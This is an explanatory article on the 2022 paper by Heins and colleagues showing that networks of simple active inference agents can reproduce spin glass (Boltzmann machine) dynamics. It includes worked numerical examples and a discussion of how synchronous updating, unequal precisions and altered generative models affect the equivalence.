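# Spin glass systems as collective active inference: the 2022 result of Conor Heins and colleagues

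## What question did the paper set out to answer?

Active inference is a theory, mostly from neuroscience, in which an agent both perceives and acts by performing (approximate) Bayesian inference on a single probabilistic model of its world. A spin glass is a statistical physics model of a network of two-valued units whose influences on one another can conflict. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) showed in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* that a network of simple active inference agents can be designed to follow the same dynamics as a spin glass, and that the network as a whole then performs a form of Bayesian inference. They also warned that the match is very fragile and that the group is not itself an active inference agent.

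Conor Heins, Brennan Klein, Daphne Demekas, Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley posted the paper on arXiv in July 2022 and contributed it to the Third International Workshop on Active Inference, held in Grenoble on 19 September 2022. Springer published the workshop volume on 22 March 2023, so some citations give 2022 and others 2023.

### Agents all the way down

The question came from the multiscale claim that groups of active inference agents form active inference agents at a higher level. On this view, a cell, the organ it helps make up, and the whole animal are all agents.

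The argument for it starts from a statistical notion of a boundary, called a Markov blanket. In a network of variables, the blanket of one variable consists of the variables that directly influence it, the variables it directly influences, and any other variables that directly influence those it influences. Once you know the values in the blanket, the variables outside it tell you nothing more about the one inside. The same idea applies to physical things. A cell's interior and the fluid around it affect each other only through the membrane, so the membrane can serve as the cell's blanket. A blanket is made up of sensory states, which the inside cannot directly influence, and active states, which the outside cannot directly influence.

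The neuroscientist Karl Friston linked the boundary to inference in *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013). He gave what he called a heuristic proof about randomly fluctuating systems that keep returning to the same states. If such a system has a Markov blanket, its internal states will appear to minimise the same quantity that Bayesian inference minimises, and so will appear to model the outside world and act on it. For a cell to fit this description, its internal states only have to change as they would if they encoded a belief.

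Blankets can also be nested. Cells in a tissue affect each other only through their surfaces, so one can leave out the interiors and describe the tissue as a population of interacting blankets. Each cell interacts with only some of the others, and Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018), in *Answering Schrödinger's question*, argue that this sparse pattern produces another blanket at the larger scale, such as the lining that separates an organ's cells from the rest of the body. They make the same argument for bodies and species. *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* extends it to organisations and nations. If having a blanket is enough for something to be described as an agent, then the system at each of these scales can be described as one.

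Heins and colleagues describe proponents of this view as saying that groups of Bayesian agents "necessarily entail" a higher-order Bayesian agent. This description fits some of the texts they cite much better than others.

It fits Ramstead and colleagues best. They write that every system of the relevant kind must possess a Markov blanket, that there are blankets "all the way up, and all the way down", and that the same surprise-reducing dynamics must operate at every level. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, makes a slightly different claim of necessity. He calls the hierarchy of levels "a necessary consequence" of any suitably random system with Markov blankets, but treats autonomous systems, whose internal states matter for their behaviour, as a special case. His account therefore makes nested blankets necessary, but it doesn't obviously imply nested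 agents in any demanding sense of the word.

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) mostly claim only that an ensemble of blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket, and they concede in their conclusion that they have not shown this to happen. They also use the word "agent" broadly, allowing it in some rudimentary sense for anything with a blanket. They say that two pendulum clocks hanging from a common beam perform "mere active inference", because each clock's motion carries information about the other's through the beam. They reserve autonomy for systems that perform "adaptive active inference", comparing possible actions by their predicted consequences. This broad use of "agent" makes the multiscale claim harder to interpret than it looks, since it would be unsurprising if a group were an agent only in the sense that a pendulum is.

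Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) gave the most careful version in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, where they simulated the nesting. Each of sixteen model cells had to infer whether it was an internal, active or sensory cell, while moving and secreting signals that matched its inferred type. The cells settled with one internal cell at the centre, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. In a second simulation, sixteen such groups arranged themselves the same way, though the team computed only one group cell by cell and represented the other fifteen by averages. The team did not specify how many cells of each type there should be or where they should sit, but every cell started with the prior belief that a blanket existed at the level above. The outcome was sensitive to such prior beliefs and to the starting positions, and Palacios and colleagues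 explicitly deny that every ensemble of this kind will organise itself hierarchically.

Friston is an author of all four works, so the strong and careful versions of the claim don't come from opposing groups of researchers. The "must" version has been published, but the simulation supports only the weaker claim that groups can form a higher-level blanket if their members start with the right beliefs.

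### Working backwards from the group

The simulation showed a boundary forming around a group, but it did not produce the group's generative model, which is the probabilistic model by which the group as a whole would relate hidden states of the world to what it observes. Without that model, it is hard to check whether the group infers anything, or to say how its "beliefs" depend on those of its members. Heins and colleagues found little theoretical or modelling work that tested the multiscale claim in general, or even proved it for one specific system.

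Heins and colleagues wanted a case small enough to solve on paper, with the members' models and the group's model both written out and a formula connecting the two. They started at the group level with a Boltzmann machine, which researchers already accept as an inference machine, and asked whether it could decompose into parts that each perform active inference. They acknowledge that they therefore designed the agents to fit the Boltzmann machine. A construction like this can show that collective inference is possible, but not that it is common.

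Following the construction takes some machinery from Bayesian inference and some from statistical physics.

### Beliefs and actions

Suppose you work in a windowless room and wonder whether it is raining. Your prior, the probability you give to rain before seeing any evidence, is 0.3. A colleague comes in with a wet umbrella. The likelihood is the probability of that observation under each hypothesis, say 0.9 if it is raining and 0.2 if it isn't. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives a probability of 0.27 for rain and a wet umbrella, and 0.14 for no rain and a wet umbrella. Dividing 0.27 by the total, 0.41, gives about 0.66. This is the posterior, your probability of rain after seeing the evidence.

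The generative model is the joint distribution behind this calculation. For a hidden state z and an observation o it is

P(o, z) = P(o | z) P(z),

the likelihood times the prior. It is a model that an agent has of its surroundings, and it can be wrong about them.

With two hypotheses the division is trivial. With very many, the total in the denominator becomes too expensive to compute, and variational inference replaces the division with a search. You choose a trial belief Q(z) and score it by its variational free energy:

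F = Σ Q(z) [ln Q(z) − ln P(o, z)], summing over the values of z.

F equals the surprise of the observation, −ln P(o), plus a measure of how far Q lies from the true posterior (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is never negative. F therefore can't go below the surprise, and it gets there exactly when Q is the posterior. In the umbrella case the surprise is −ln 0.41, or about 0.89. If you ignore the umbrella and keep believing in rain at 0.3, F is about 1.16; if you move to 0.66 it drops to 0.89. Lowering free energy and approaching the Bayesian answer are the same thing. (The agents in the paper face a problem simple enough that the search lands on the exact posterior.)

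Variational free energy grades beliefs about an observation that has already arrived. Choosing an action requires a score for outcomes that haven't happened yet, and active inference uses expected free energy for this. The theory has an unusual way of representing what an agent wants: as a probability distribution over outcomes, with preferred outcomes getting high probability. In general the score also favours actions that reduce uncertainty, but in the model of Heins and colleagues only the part about preferences remains:

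G(u) = −Σ Q(o′ | u) ln P̃(o′), summing over the outcomes o′.

Here Q(o′ | u) is the predicted probability of outcome o′ after action u, and P̃(o′) is the preference. A lower G is better. Suppose you have to go out, and your preference assigns probability 0.95 to being dry and 0.05 to being wet. If it is raining and you have no umbrella, you will certainly get wet. Taking an umbrella, which keeps you dry for certain, scores about 0.05, and going without one scores about 1.99. The agent then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−G), so it takes the umbrella about 87% of the time. It sometimes takes the worse action, and this randomness is useful when the agents have to imitate a physical system.

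### Spins and energies

A spin σᵢ is a variable with two values, +1 (up) and −1 (down). Physicists introduced spins to model magnets, where each one stands for a tiny magnetic moment. A configuration assigns a value to every spin, and each configuration has an energy:

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ − Σ hᵢ σᵢ.

The first sum runs over pairs of connected spins, counting each pair once. The energy is lower when the two spins agree if the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive, and when they differ if it is negative. The second sum gives each spin its own bias hᵢ towards up or down, as an external magnetic field would.

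Energy determines how often each configuration turns up in the long run. In a system at equilibrium the probability of a configuration is

p = exp(−βE) / Z,

the Boltzmann distribution. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is the inverse temperature. When β is large, the system spends nearly all its time in the lowest-energy configurations; when β is close to zero, it visits all of them about equally.

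In a uniform Ising model every coupling has the same value, while in a spin glass the couplings differ from pair to pair and can conflict. For example, if three spins form a triangle with zero biases, β = 1 and all three couplings at +1, then "all up" and "all down" have energy −3, the other six configurations have energy +1, and all three spins match about 95% of the time. If one coupling changes to −1, two pairs have lower energy when their spins match and the third when its spins differ. No configuration can satisfy all three pairs, which physicists call frustration, and six configurations tie for the lowest energy, at −1, instead of two. Heins and colleagues use "spin glass" broadly enough to include the uniform Ising model. Their first result concerns uniform couplings, and they introduce varying couplings afterwards.

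The Boltzmann distribution gives the long-run frequencies but no rule for moving from one configuration to the next. Glauber dynamics, from a 1963 paper by the physicist Roy Glauber, is one such rule. Pick a spin, work out the energy difference ΔᵢE between having it down and having it up, and set it to up with probability

P(σᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β ΔᵢE)), where ΔᵢE = 2 (Σ Jᵢⱼ σⱼ + hᵢ).

The procedure then repeats with another spin. Suppose a spin has four neighbours, three up and one down, with couplings of 0.5, no bias and β equal to 1. The energy difference between its two states is 2, so it goes up with probability 0.88. At a much higher temperature, with β at 0.1, the probability is 0.55.

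The energy is a property of the whole system, but when spin i flips, every term that doesn't involve it cancels out of the energy difference. The difference therefore depends only on the spin's neighbours and its own bias. Since a unit with only local information can behave exactly as the global energy determines, it is plausible to replace the spin with an agent.

The rule produces the right frequencies because its formula gives "up" the same probability as the Boltzmann distribution does when the values of all the other spins are known. If the configurations already follow the Boltzmann distribution, redrawing one spin from that conditional probability leaves the distribution unchanged. The Boltzmann distribution is therefore the stationary distribution of the dynamics, and the system converges to it from any starting point if every spin is updated repeatedly.

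### How a physical system can infer

A Boltzmann machine is a network of two-valued units with symmetric weights, so any two connected units affect each other equally strongly. Mathematically, it is a spin glass. It can also be interpreted as an inference machine, and for this Heins and colleagues cite work by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, beginning with *Optimal perceptual inference* (1983).

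Some of the units, the visible ones, stay fixed at values that represent data, while the rest keep updating by Glauber dynamics. A fixed unit adds a constant to the energy difference of each free unit it is connected to, so it acts like an extra bias. The free units settle into a new stationary distribution, which is the posterior over their configurations given the values of the visible units. The energy function defines a joint distribution over all the units, which serves as the generative model, and fixing the visible units corresponds to making an observation.

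The frustrated triangle can serve as a very small Boltzmann machine, with the negative coupling between units 1 and 3. Before any observation, each unit is up half of the time. If unit 1 is fixed at up, unit 2, which tends to match it, is up about 66% of the time, and unit 3, which tends to take the opposite state, is up about 34% of the time. If the units stood for three yes-or-no propositions, these would be the correct Bayesian probabilities that the second and third are true, given that the first is.

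A Boltzmann machine samples one configuration after another instead of calculating the posterior probabilities explicitly. You can estimate those probabilities from how often each configuration appears over a long run. The hidden causes the machine infers are the states of its own free units, which represent something in the outside world only if somebody has chosen or trained the weights for that purpose. Boltzmann machines can learn their weights from data, but Heins and colleagues keep the weights fixed and study only the inference.

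## How does a group of Bayesian agents come to behave like a spin glass?

An agent can replace a spin if it responds to the same neighbours and points up with the probability given by the Glauber rule. Heins and colleagues build such an agent, which first forms a belief from its neighbours' spins and then acts on it. The first step is exact and easy to check, but the second has a gap that a small change closes.

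### What one agent believes

Each agent sees its neighbours' spins but not its own. It assumes that a single hidden state z, which is also either up (+1) or down (−1), causes all the spins it sees. Heins and colleagues suggest that one could read z as a rough average of the neighbours' spins, but z exists only in the agent's model.

The agent's generative model consists of a likelihood for each neighbour's spin σⱼ and a prior over z:

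P(σⱼ | z) = exp(γσⱼz) / (2 cosh γ)

P(z) = exp(ζz) / (2 cosh ζ)

The denominators only make the probabilities add up to one (2 cosh γ is short for e^γ + e^−γ). The sensory precision γ sets how strongly the agent takes a neighbour's spin as evidence about z. If γ is 0.5, the agent expects each neighbour to match z 73% of the time. If γ is zero, it expects a match half the time, so the neighbours' spins give it no information about z. If γ is negative, it expects each neighbour to differ from z more often than not. The prior precision ζ sets the agent's leaning before it observes its neighbours, towards up if ζ is positive and down if ζ is negative.

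The agent also assumes that its neighbours' spins are independent of one another once z is known, so it can simply multiply their likelihoods. Bayes' rule then gives

P(z = +1 | σ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γ Σ σⱼ))),

where the sum runs over the neighbours. This is easier to read in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of up divided by the probability of down. The prior contributes 2ζ, each neighbour that is up adds 2γ, and each neighbour that is down subtracts 2γ.

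Suppose an agent has four neighbours, three up and one down, with γ = 0.5 and ζ = 0. If z is up, the probability of what the agent sees is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.105. If z is down, it is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.014. Because ζ = 0, the prior is even, so the posterior probability that z is up is 0.105 / 0.119, or about 0.88. For an agent with ζ = −0.5, the prior probability that z is up is 0.27, and the same evidence raises it to 0.73.

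The agent's confidence depends only on the difference between the number of neighbours that are up and the number that are down. It is as confident with 51 of 100 neighbours up as with three of four up, because the difference is two in both cases.

The independence assumption is false within the group. An agent's neighbours may be observing each other, and they respond to the agent's own earlier spins, so part of what it counts as evidence is an effect of those spins.

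### From a belief to a spin

Heins and colleagues connect belief to action by adding an outcome called the optimality variable. It is +1 if the agent's spin matches z and −1 if it doesn't, and the agent prefers +1. They conclude that the agent goes up with probability equal to its belief that z is up, so an agent with a belief of 0.88 goes up 88% of the time. Its spin is then a noisy public signal of its private belief, and its neighbours use that signal as evidence in turn.

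This rule is known as probability matching, and it makes an agent right less often than always choosing the more probable option. The agent with a belief of 0.88 would expect to match z 88% of the time if it always went up, but only 79% of the time if it went up at random with probability 0.88. Active inference software doesn't usually default to probability matching either. *pymdp* (2022) describes a code library that picks the most probable action unless the user asks for random sampling, and even then its default setting strongly favours the most probable one.

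Some animals do seem to behave this way, however. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2011), in *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching*, had already built almost the same agent to explain how fish choose between two places. Each fish in their model estimates which place is better, using its private information and the choices of the fish that went before it. It treats those choices as independent evidence and goes to place y with probability

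1 / (1 + a s^−Δn).

Here Δn is the number of fish that have chosen y minus the number that have chosen the other place, s is how many times more likely a fish is to choose correctly than wrongly, and a is the odds against y given only the fish's private information. Setting s = e^2γ and a = e^−2ζ gives the spin agent's formula.

Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja compared the model with existing experiments on three-spined sticklebacks. In these, groups of two, four or eight fish chose between two refuges after the experimenters moved resin replicas of fish towards one or both. An s of 2.5, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.46, fitted all three kinds of experiment well. The two researchers preferred probability matching to a threshold rule because real fish don't all behave the same way in the same situation, and because probability matching needs no extra parameter for noise. The main difference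 from the spin agents is that each fish in the model chooses only once instead of continually revising its choice.

They also checked the independence assumption by building a second model in which each fish allows for the others having followed one another. The simpler model approximates it well, except when many fish have gone one way and a single fish then goes the other. In the second model, that dissenter can outweigh all the others, because its choice carries much more information than the choices of fish that were following. A spin agent doesn't make this inference and only counts how many fish went each way.

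### The gap in the action step

Heins and colleagues want probability matching to follow from expected free energy, and it does so only roughly. Write φ for the agent's belief that z is up, and let ω be the precision of its preference, so that it assigns probability e^ω / (e^ω + e^−ω) to the preferred outcome, a match. If the agent goes up, it expects a match with probability φ; if it goes down, with probability 1 − φ. The expected free energy is then −ω(2φ − 1) for going up and +ω(2φ − 1) for going down, plus a constant that is the same for both. Turning these scores into probabilities in the usual way gives

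P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ω(2φ − 1))).

This formula doesn't appear in the 2022 paper, but it follows directly from the paper's definitions. The table compares it with probability matching.

| Belief in up (φ) | Probability of going up, ω = 1 | Probability of going up, ω = 5 | Probability matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
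| 0.88 | 0.82 | more than 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 0.88 | more than 0.99 | 1.00 |

With ω = 1, the agent chooses up with a probability close to its belief in up, as long as that belief is near one half. An agent that is certain of up still chooses down 12% of the time. As ω grows, the agent chooses the more likely state more often, and in the limit it always does, like a spin at zero temperature. A group of such agents can then get stuck in one configuration instead of sampling many.

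Heins and colleagues take ω to be infinite and then introduce a scaling factor meant to straighten the S-shaped curve so that the action probability is approximately φ. Even on the most charitable reading, in which the factor shrinks as ω grows so that their product stays finite, the product just replaces ω in the formula above, and no value of it makes the curve straight. The best value, about 1.4, still leaves errors of up to 0.06.

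Errors of that size matter if you want an exact equivalence. In an Ising model with equal couplings, each additional up neighbour raises the log-odds by the same amount. For an agent with four neighbours, γ = 0.5 and ζ = 0, the log-odds should rise from 2 to 4 when the number of up neighbours goes from three to four. With ω = 1 they rise from about 1.5 to 1.9, which no set of pairwise couplings can produce.

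A different calculation gives φ exactly. Assume that both actions are equally likely beforehand, suppose that the agent's spin will match z, and ask which action the agent took:

P(up | match) = ½φ / (½φ + ½(1 − φ)) = φ.

The two calculations use the same quantities but take the logarithm at different points. Expected free energy averages the logarithm of the preference over possible outcomes, so under an infinitely strong preference, any chance of a mismatch makes it infinite, whichever option the agent chooses. The second calculation uses the probability of a match directly, so it stays finite.

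This repair comes from control as inference, a neighbouring theory that treats reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares it with active inference; Christopher Buckley co-wrote both that paper and the spin glass paper. In control as inference, the agent assumes that it will have acted optimally and infers its action from that assumption. In active inference, the agent's preference is built into a biased prior over what it will observe. The spin agent is a bit of a hybrid, since it has a biased prior over an optimality variable.

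Conditioning on success also differs from planning. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes marginal inference, which leaves every action with some probability, from planning, which looks for the policy with the best result. A spin agent that planned in this sense would always go up when φ was above one half, so the group would be back at zero temperature.

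The mapping to a spin glass still holds exactly for agents that sample their spins from their posterior over z. Expected free energy, as Heins and colleagues use it, only approximates this sampling rule, so "active inference" is not an exact description of these agents.

### From precisions to couplings

With the sampling rule in place, the rest is mostly a matter of comparing two formulas. The first is the probability that agent i goes up, and the second is the Glauber rule for spin i with equal couplings:

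P(σᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζᵢ + γ Σ σⱼ)))

P(σᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(hᵢ + J Σ σⱼ)))

The sensory precision γ equals the coupling J times the inverse temperature β, and the prior precision ζᵢ equals the bias hᵢ times β, so the precisions equal the coupling and bias when β is 1. This means you can't tell strong couplings from a low temperature by watching the spins. If the agents have no prior leanings, raising γ, which makes them all trust one another more, has the same effect as cooling a magnet.

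Provided that the agents update one at a time, the group's configurations therefore settle into the Boltzmann distribution for the energy

E = −γ Σ σᵢσⱼ − Σ ζᵢσᵢ,

with the first sum over connected pairs. No agent knows this energy or tries to lower it. The construction also works in reverse: given a spin glass, you can write down a group of agents that samples from it.

The comparison also explains why the agent's false assumption about its neighbours does no harm. The product of its prior and its likelihoods is proportional to exp(ζz + γ Σ σⱼz). The terms of the group's energy that involve spin i, with their signs reversed, are ζσᵢ + γ Σ σⱼσᵢ. The exponent in the agent's generative model is the same expression, except that z, which the agent takes to be a hidden cause of its neighbours' behaviour, replaces the agent's own spin σᵢ. The model leaves out any couplings among the neighbours,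 but those cancel out of the energy difference.

So far every agent has trusted every neighbour equally, which gives a uniform Ising model. Heins and colleagues next let an agent assign a different precision γⱼ to each neighbour, so γ Σ σⱼ becomes Σ γⱼσⱼ. Suppose an agent with no prior leaning has one up neighbour with γ = 1 and two down neighbours with γ = 0.25 each. The weighted sum is 0.5, so the agent goes up with probability 0.73 although most of its neighbours are down. If some precisions are negative, so that the agents in some pairs each treat the other's spin as evidence for the opposite spin, the group can also reproduce a frustrated spin glass. The two members of a pair must assign each other the same precision.

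A group like this is a Boltzmann machine. Heins and colleagues give its weights as W = 2γ and its biases as θ = 2ζ, which looks inconsistent with J = γ and h = ζ. The factor of two comes from the convention for the units. They use the rule that a unit switches on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ Wx − θ)), which suits units with the values 0 and 1. A spin's value changes by 2 when it flips, not by 1. For ±1 units with the energy −½ Σ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − Σ θᵢxᵢ, where the first sum counts each pair twice, the exponent therefore doubles and the match is simply W = γ and θ = ζ. (If you actually recode the spins as 0 and 1, you get W = 4γ, and the biases change too.)

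A simulation that uses W = 2γ and θ = 2ζ in the energy for ±1 units runs at half the correct temperature. The agent with three of its four neighbours up then goes up with probability 0.98 instead of 0.88.

### Three agents in a row

The smallest interesting group is a chain of three agents in which the second sees the first and third, and they see only the second. Let γ be 0.5 for every link and ζ be zero for every agent. If all three are free, each is up half the time.

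Now hold the first agent at up, whatever it sees. For the second agent, this has the same effect as a prior precision of 0.5. Four configurations of the other two remain, and the Boltzmann distribution gives their probabilities:

| Second agent | Third agent | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up | up | 0.53 |
| up | down | 0.20 |
| down | up | 0.07 |
| down | down | 0.20 |

The second agent is up with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.61. These are the correct Bayesian posteriors for the two spins, given the first. The third agent's probability is closer to 0.5 because the first spin is weaker evidence about spins farther down the chain.

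No agent ever holds these probabilities as beliefs. The second agent is up 73% of the time, but its belief in up is 0.88 when the third is up and 0.50 when the third is down. The third agent is up 61% of the time, but its belief in up is 0.73 when the second is up and 0.27 when the second is down. As in any Boltzmann machine, the posterior exists only as long-run frequencies. It also includes a correlation between the second and third agents that no agent represents. They agree 73% of the time, whereas independent spins with the same individual probabilities would agree only 55% of the time.

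The chain also shows how much the action step matters. If the agents chose their spins by expected free energy with ω = 1, updating in random order, the second agent's spin would be up 69% of the time and the third's 58%, instead of 73% and 61%. With an infinitely strong preference, both spins would eventually stay up permanently, and the group would report certainty from one weak piece of evidence.

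In the chain, the group infers the spins of its two free members, while each agent infers its own z, which doesn't appear in the group's model. The third agent can see the second agent's spin, so it isn't uncertain about that spin.

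## Which changes break the equivalence?

Heins and colleagues name three conditions for the equivalence. The agents must update one at a time, the two agents in each connected pair must assign each other the same precision, and each agent must use a very specific generative model. They leave open whether a group that breaks one of these conditions still infers anything, but groups of two or three agents are enough to answer this. If the agents update simultaneously, the group still infers, but with a different model. If connected agents assign each other unequal precisions, the group no longer infers, at least in the sense in which a Boltzmann machine does. Changing the agents' own generative model can have either effect.

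### Acting at the same time

When two agents observe each other, with γ = 0.5 and no prior bias toward either spin, an agent that updates matches the other's spin with probability 0.73. If the agents take turns updating (asynchronous updating), they agree 73% of the time, as the Boltzmann distribution predicts.

If the two agents update simultaneously (synchronous updating), each has a 0.73 probability of matching the spin that the other is about to replace. Agents that agree now will still agree after the update if both match or both fail to match, which has probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61. If they disagree now, the probability that they will still disagree is also 0.61. Agreement and disagreement are equally persistent, so the agents agree only 50% of the time.

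Heins and colleagues derive the energy that replaces the usual one when everyone updates at once:

E = −ζ Σ σᵢ − Σ ln(2 cosh(ζ + γ Σ σⱼ)),

where the innermost sum runs over the neighbours of agent i. For the pair, cosh(0.5) and cosh(−0.5) are equal, so all four configurations have the same energy. In larger groups the formula couples agents that share a neighbour, even if they can't see each other.

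*Two-cycles in spin systems* credits the first derivation of this energy to Peretto (1984), in *Collective properties of neural networks*. Physicists call it a pseudo-Hamiltonian because, unlike an ordinary Hamiltonian (an energy function), it changes with the temperature.

The formula becomes much simpler if you consider two successive configurations together. Multiply the stationary probability of the current configuration σ by the probability that σ′ comes next, and the cosh terms cancel:

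P(σ, σ′) ∝ exp(ζ Σ σᵢ + ζ Σ σ′ᵢ + γ Σ σ′ᵢσⱼ),

where the last sum runs over each agent i and each of its neighbours j. This is a Boltzmann machine with two units per agent, one for its present spin and one for its next. Every link runs between the two layers. *Parallel simulation of two-dimensional Ising models using Probabilistic Cellular Automata* (2019) uses the same kind of two-layer graph to represent pairs of configurations. The group keeps redrawing one whole layer given the other, which is a valid way to sample from such a machine. It therefore still performs Bayesian inference, but under a different generative model.

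When the agents in the three-agent chain update together, with the first held at up as before, the other two are each up as often as when they take turns, so the posterior for each agent taken separately is still correct. But the two agree with each other only 55% of the time, as independent spins would, rather than 73%. The correlation now appears between the second agent's spin at one step and the third agent's spin at the next, which agree 73% of the time.

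Comparing successive steps recovers the original answer whenever you can divide the free agents into two sets with links only between the sets, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. The two-layer machine then splits into two independent copies of the original, each combining the present spins of one set with the next spins of the other. The square lattice that Heins and colleagues use as their illustration divides this way, but three agents that all watch one another do not. With γ = 0.5, any two of those three agree 81% of the time if the agents take turns and 63% if they update together. Comparing successive steps gives 74%, not the original 81%.

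For some purposes, the update schedule hardly matters. A Hopfield network stores patterns as low-energy configurations and updates its units in turn, while Little's model updates them all at once. *Spin-glass models of neural networks* showed that the two have identical long-run behaviour over a range of temperatures, for very large networks that store a fixed number of patterns. *The Little-Hopfield model on a Random Graph* found that they also retrieve patterns equally well when each unit has a limited number of connections. These results concern large-scale properties, such as which stored pattern the network ends up near, not the exact probability of each configuration.

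*Inverse statistical problems* (2017) points out that simultaneous updating requires a central clock, which makes it unrealistic for biological networks. Agents that act at independent random moments almost never act at the same time, so the original equivalence holds for them as long as they see one another's current spins. If they see those spins with a delay, the equivalence can fail again.

### Trusting unequally

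Now suppose that agent 1 assigns a precision of 1 to agent 2, and agent 2 ignores agent 1. They update one at a time in random order. When agent 1 updates, it matches agent 2 with probability 0.88. When agent 2 updates, it picks a spin at random, so they then agree with probability 0.5. Each makes half of the updates, so overall they agree 69% of the time.

The group behaves differently from a pair in which both agents use the average precision, 0.5, and so agree 73% of the time. The difference in agreement grows as agent 1's trust increases. The group's agreement can never exceed 75%, because agent 2 keeps choosing at random, while a pair with the averaged precision would approach 100%.

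Detailed balance also fails. It requires each change of configuration to occur as often as its reverse in the long run. In 1,000 updates, this pair goes from "both up" to "only agent 1 up" about 86 times and makes the reverse change about 39 times. The net movement runs from "both up" to "only agent 1 up", then to "both down", then to "only agent 2 up", and back to the start. In this cycle, agent 2 changes its spin and agent 1 follows. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* proves more generally that, for two-valued units that update simultaneously, detailed balance holds if and only if the couplings are symmetric.

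Unequal precisions ruin the inference because fixing an agent's spin is no longer equivalent to observing it. If you hold agent 2 at up, agent 1 is up 88% of the time, but if you hold agent 1 at up, agent 2 is up 50% of the time. In any joint distribution, if agent 2's spin is evidence about agent 1's, then agent 1's is also evidence about agent 2's, so no joint distribution can produce both percentages. They correctly describe what happens if somebody forces an agent's spin, but they aren't posteriors from a single model. The circulation isn't the cause, because agents with equal precisions that update in a fixed order can also violate detailed balance, and they still sample from the right Boltzmann distribution, since each single update leaves it unchanged.

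This suggests a general test. Each agent's rule is a conditional distribution: it gives the probability of the agent's spin given the others. The rules are compatible if some joint distribution has all of them as its conditionals. To check this, start from any configuration and flip one spin at a time until you return to it. For each flip, take the odds of the new spin against the old one under that agent's rule. If the rules are compatible, these odds multiply to 1 for every such round trip. (The converse holds too, as long as no rule gives a spin zero probability.)

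Two agents that both start up return to that state if agent 1 flips, then agent 2, then agent 1 again, then agent 2 again. If both precisions are 0.5, the odds of the four flips are 0.37, 2.72, 0.37 and 2.72, which multiply to 1. In the unequal pair, the odds are 0.14, 1, 0.14 and 1, which multiply to about 0.02.

David Heckerman and colleagues studied this situation in 2000 under the name "dependency networks". A researcher estimates each conditional distribution in such a network separately from data, so the conditionals may not be consistent with any single joint distribution. Updating the variables in turn still leads to a stationary distribution, but if the conditionals are incompatible, that distribution can depend on the order of the updates, and its conditionals won't all match the estimated ones.

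Spisak and Friston (2025), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, seem to contradict the result for the unequal pair. They derive networks much like Boltzmann machines from the free energy principle, Friston's theory that things with Markov blankets appear to infer what lies outside them. Their networks can have asymmetric couplings, but they conclude that the stationary distribution depends only on the symmetric part, the average of the two couplings in each pair. By that reasoning, the unequal pair should agree 73% of the time.

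Spisak and Friston use different units, each with a continuous state between −1 and +1. They treat the network's movement as a flow with two components. One descends the energy landscape, and the other circulates along contours of equal energy, like a ball circling inside a bowl. They assume that the circulating flow is divergence-free, meaning that it carries as much probability into each region as out of it, so it leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. If the asymmetric part of the couplings drives only this circulation, the symmetric part alone determines the distribution.

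Two-valued agents that update in turn can't move along contours of constant energy. In the pair, every flip turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse, so it changes the energy. Continuous states don't guarantee the result either. Suppose each state in the unequal pair lies between −1 and +1, and the coupling is 5 in one direction and zero in the other. If the agents take turns drawing their states from the conditional distributions that Spisak and Friston use, the product of the two states averages about 0.17, whereas the averaged coupling of 2.5 would give 0.28. The divergence-free flow is therefore a substantial extra assumption.

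Spisak and Friston later weakened the claim. In their revision of *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* for the journal *Neurocomputing*, they limit the original derivation to symmetric couplings. For asymmetric couplings, they now argue that the distribution is "approximately preserved" because the network's learning rule makes its stored patterns less correlated, which they expect to keep the circulation close to the contours. They leave a rigorous treatment to future work and describe the argument as heuristic in their *Rebuttal letter* to the journal's reviewers.

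In a simulation, they also showed a network the handwritten digits 1, 2 and 3 repeatedly in that order. The network developed asymmetric couplings and then ran through the digits in the same order without any input. This is good evidence that circulation can store a sequence, but it doesn't test whether the stationary distribution is the predicted one. Even if the approximation is good for trained networks, the argument doesn't extend it to agents whose precisions are unequal for some other reason.

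In the same work, however, the couplings became nearly symmetric when the training patterns arrived in random order. Learning can therefore sometimes produce the symmetry that Heins and colleagues had to impose for the equivalence to hold.

### Changing what an agent believes

Two agents are too few to show how much the generative model matters, because an agent with one neighbour has only two possible beliefs, one for when it sees up and one for when it sees down, and some choice of γ and ζ reproduces both. Suppose an agent expects its neighbour to be up 90% of the time if z is up, and 50% of the time if z is down. Seeing down is then much stronger evidence than seeing up. With an even prior, this agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one with γ = 0.55 and ζ = −0.26. If both agents use this model, the pair is still a spin glass.

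The equivalence also holds for larger groups, provided that each agent infers one hidden state and treats its neighbours as independent evidence. Each neighbour then adds one amount to the log-odds when it is up and another when it is down, whatever the exact likelihood. The equivalence requires this additivity and equal precisions within each pair, but not the paper's particular likelihood.

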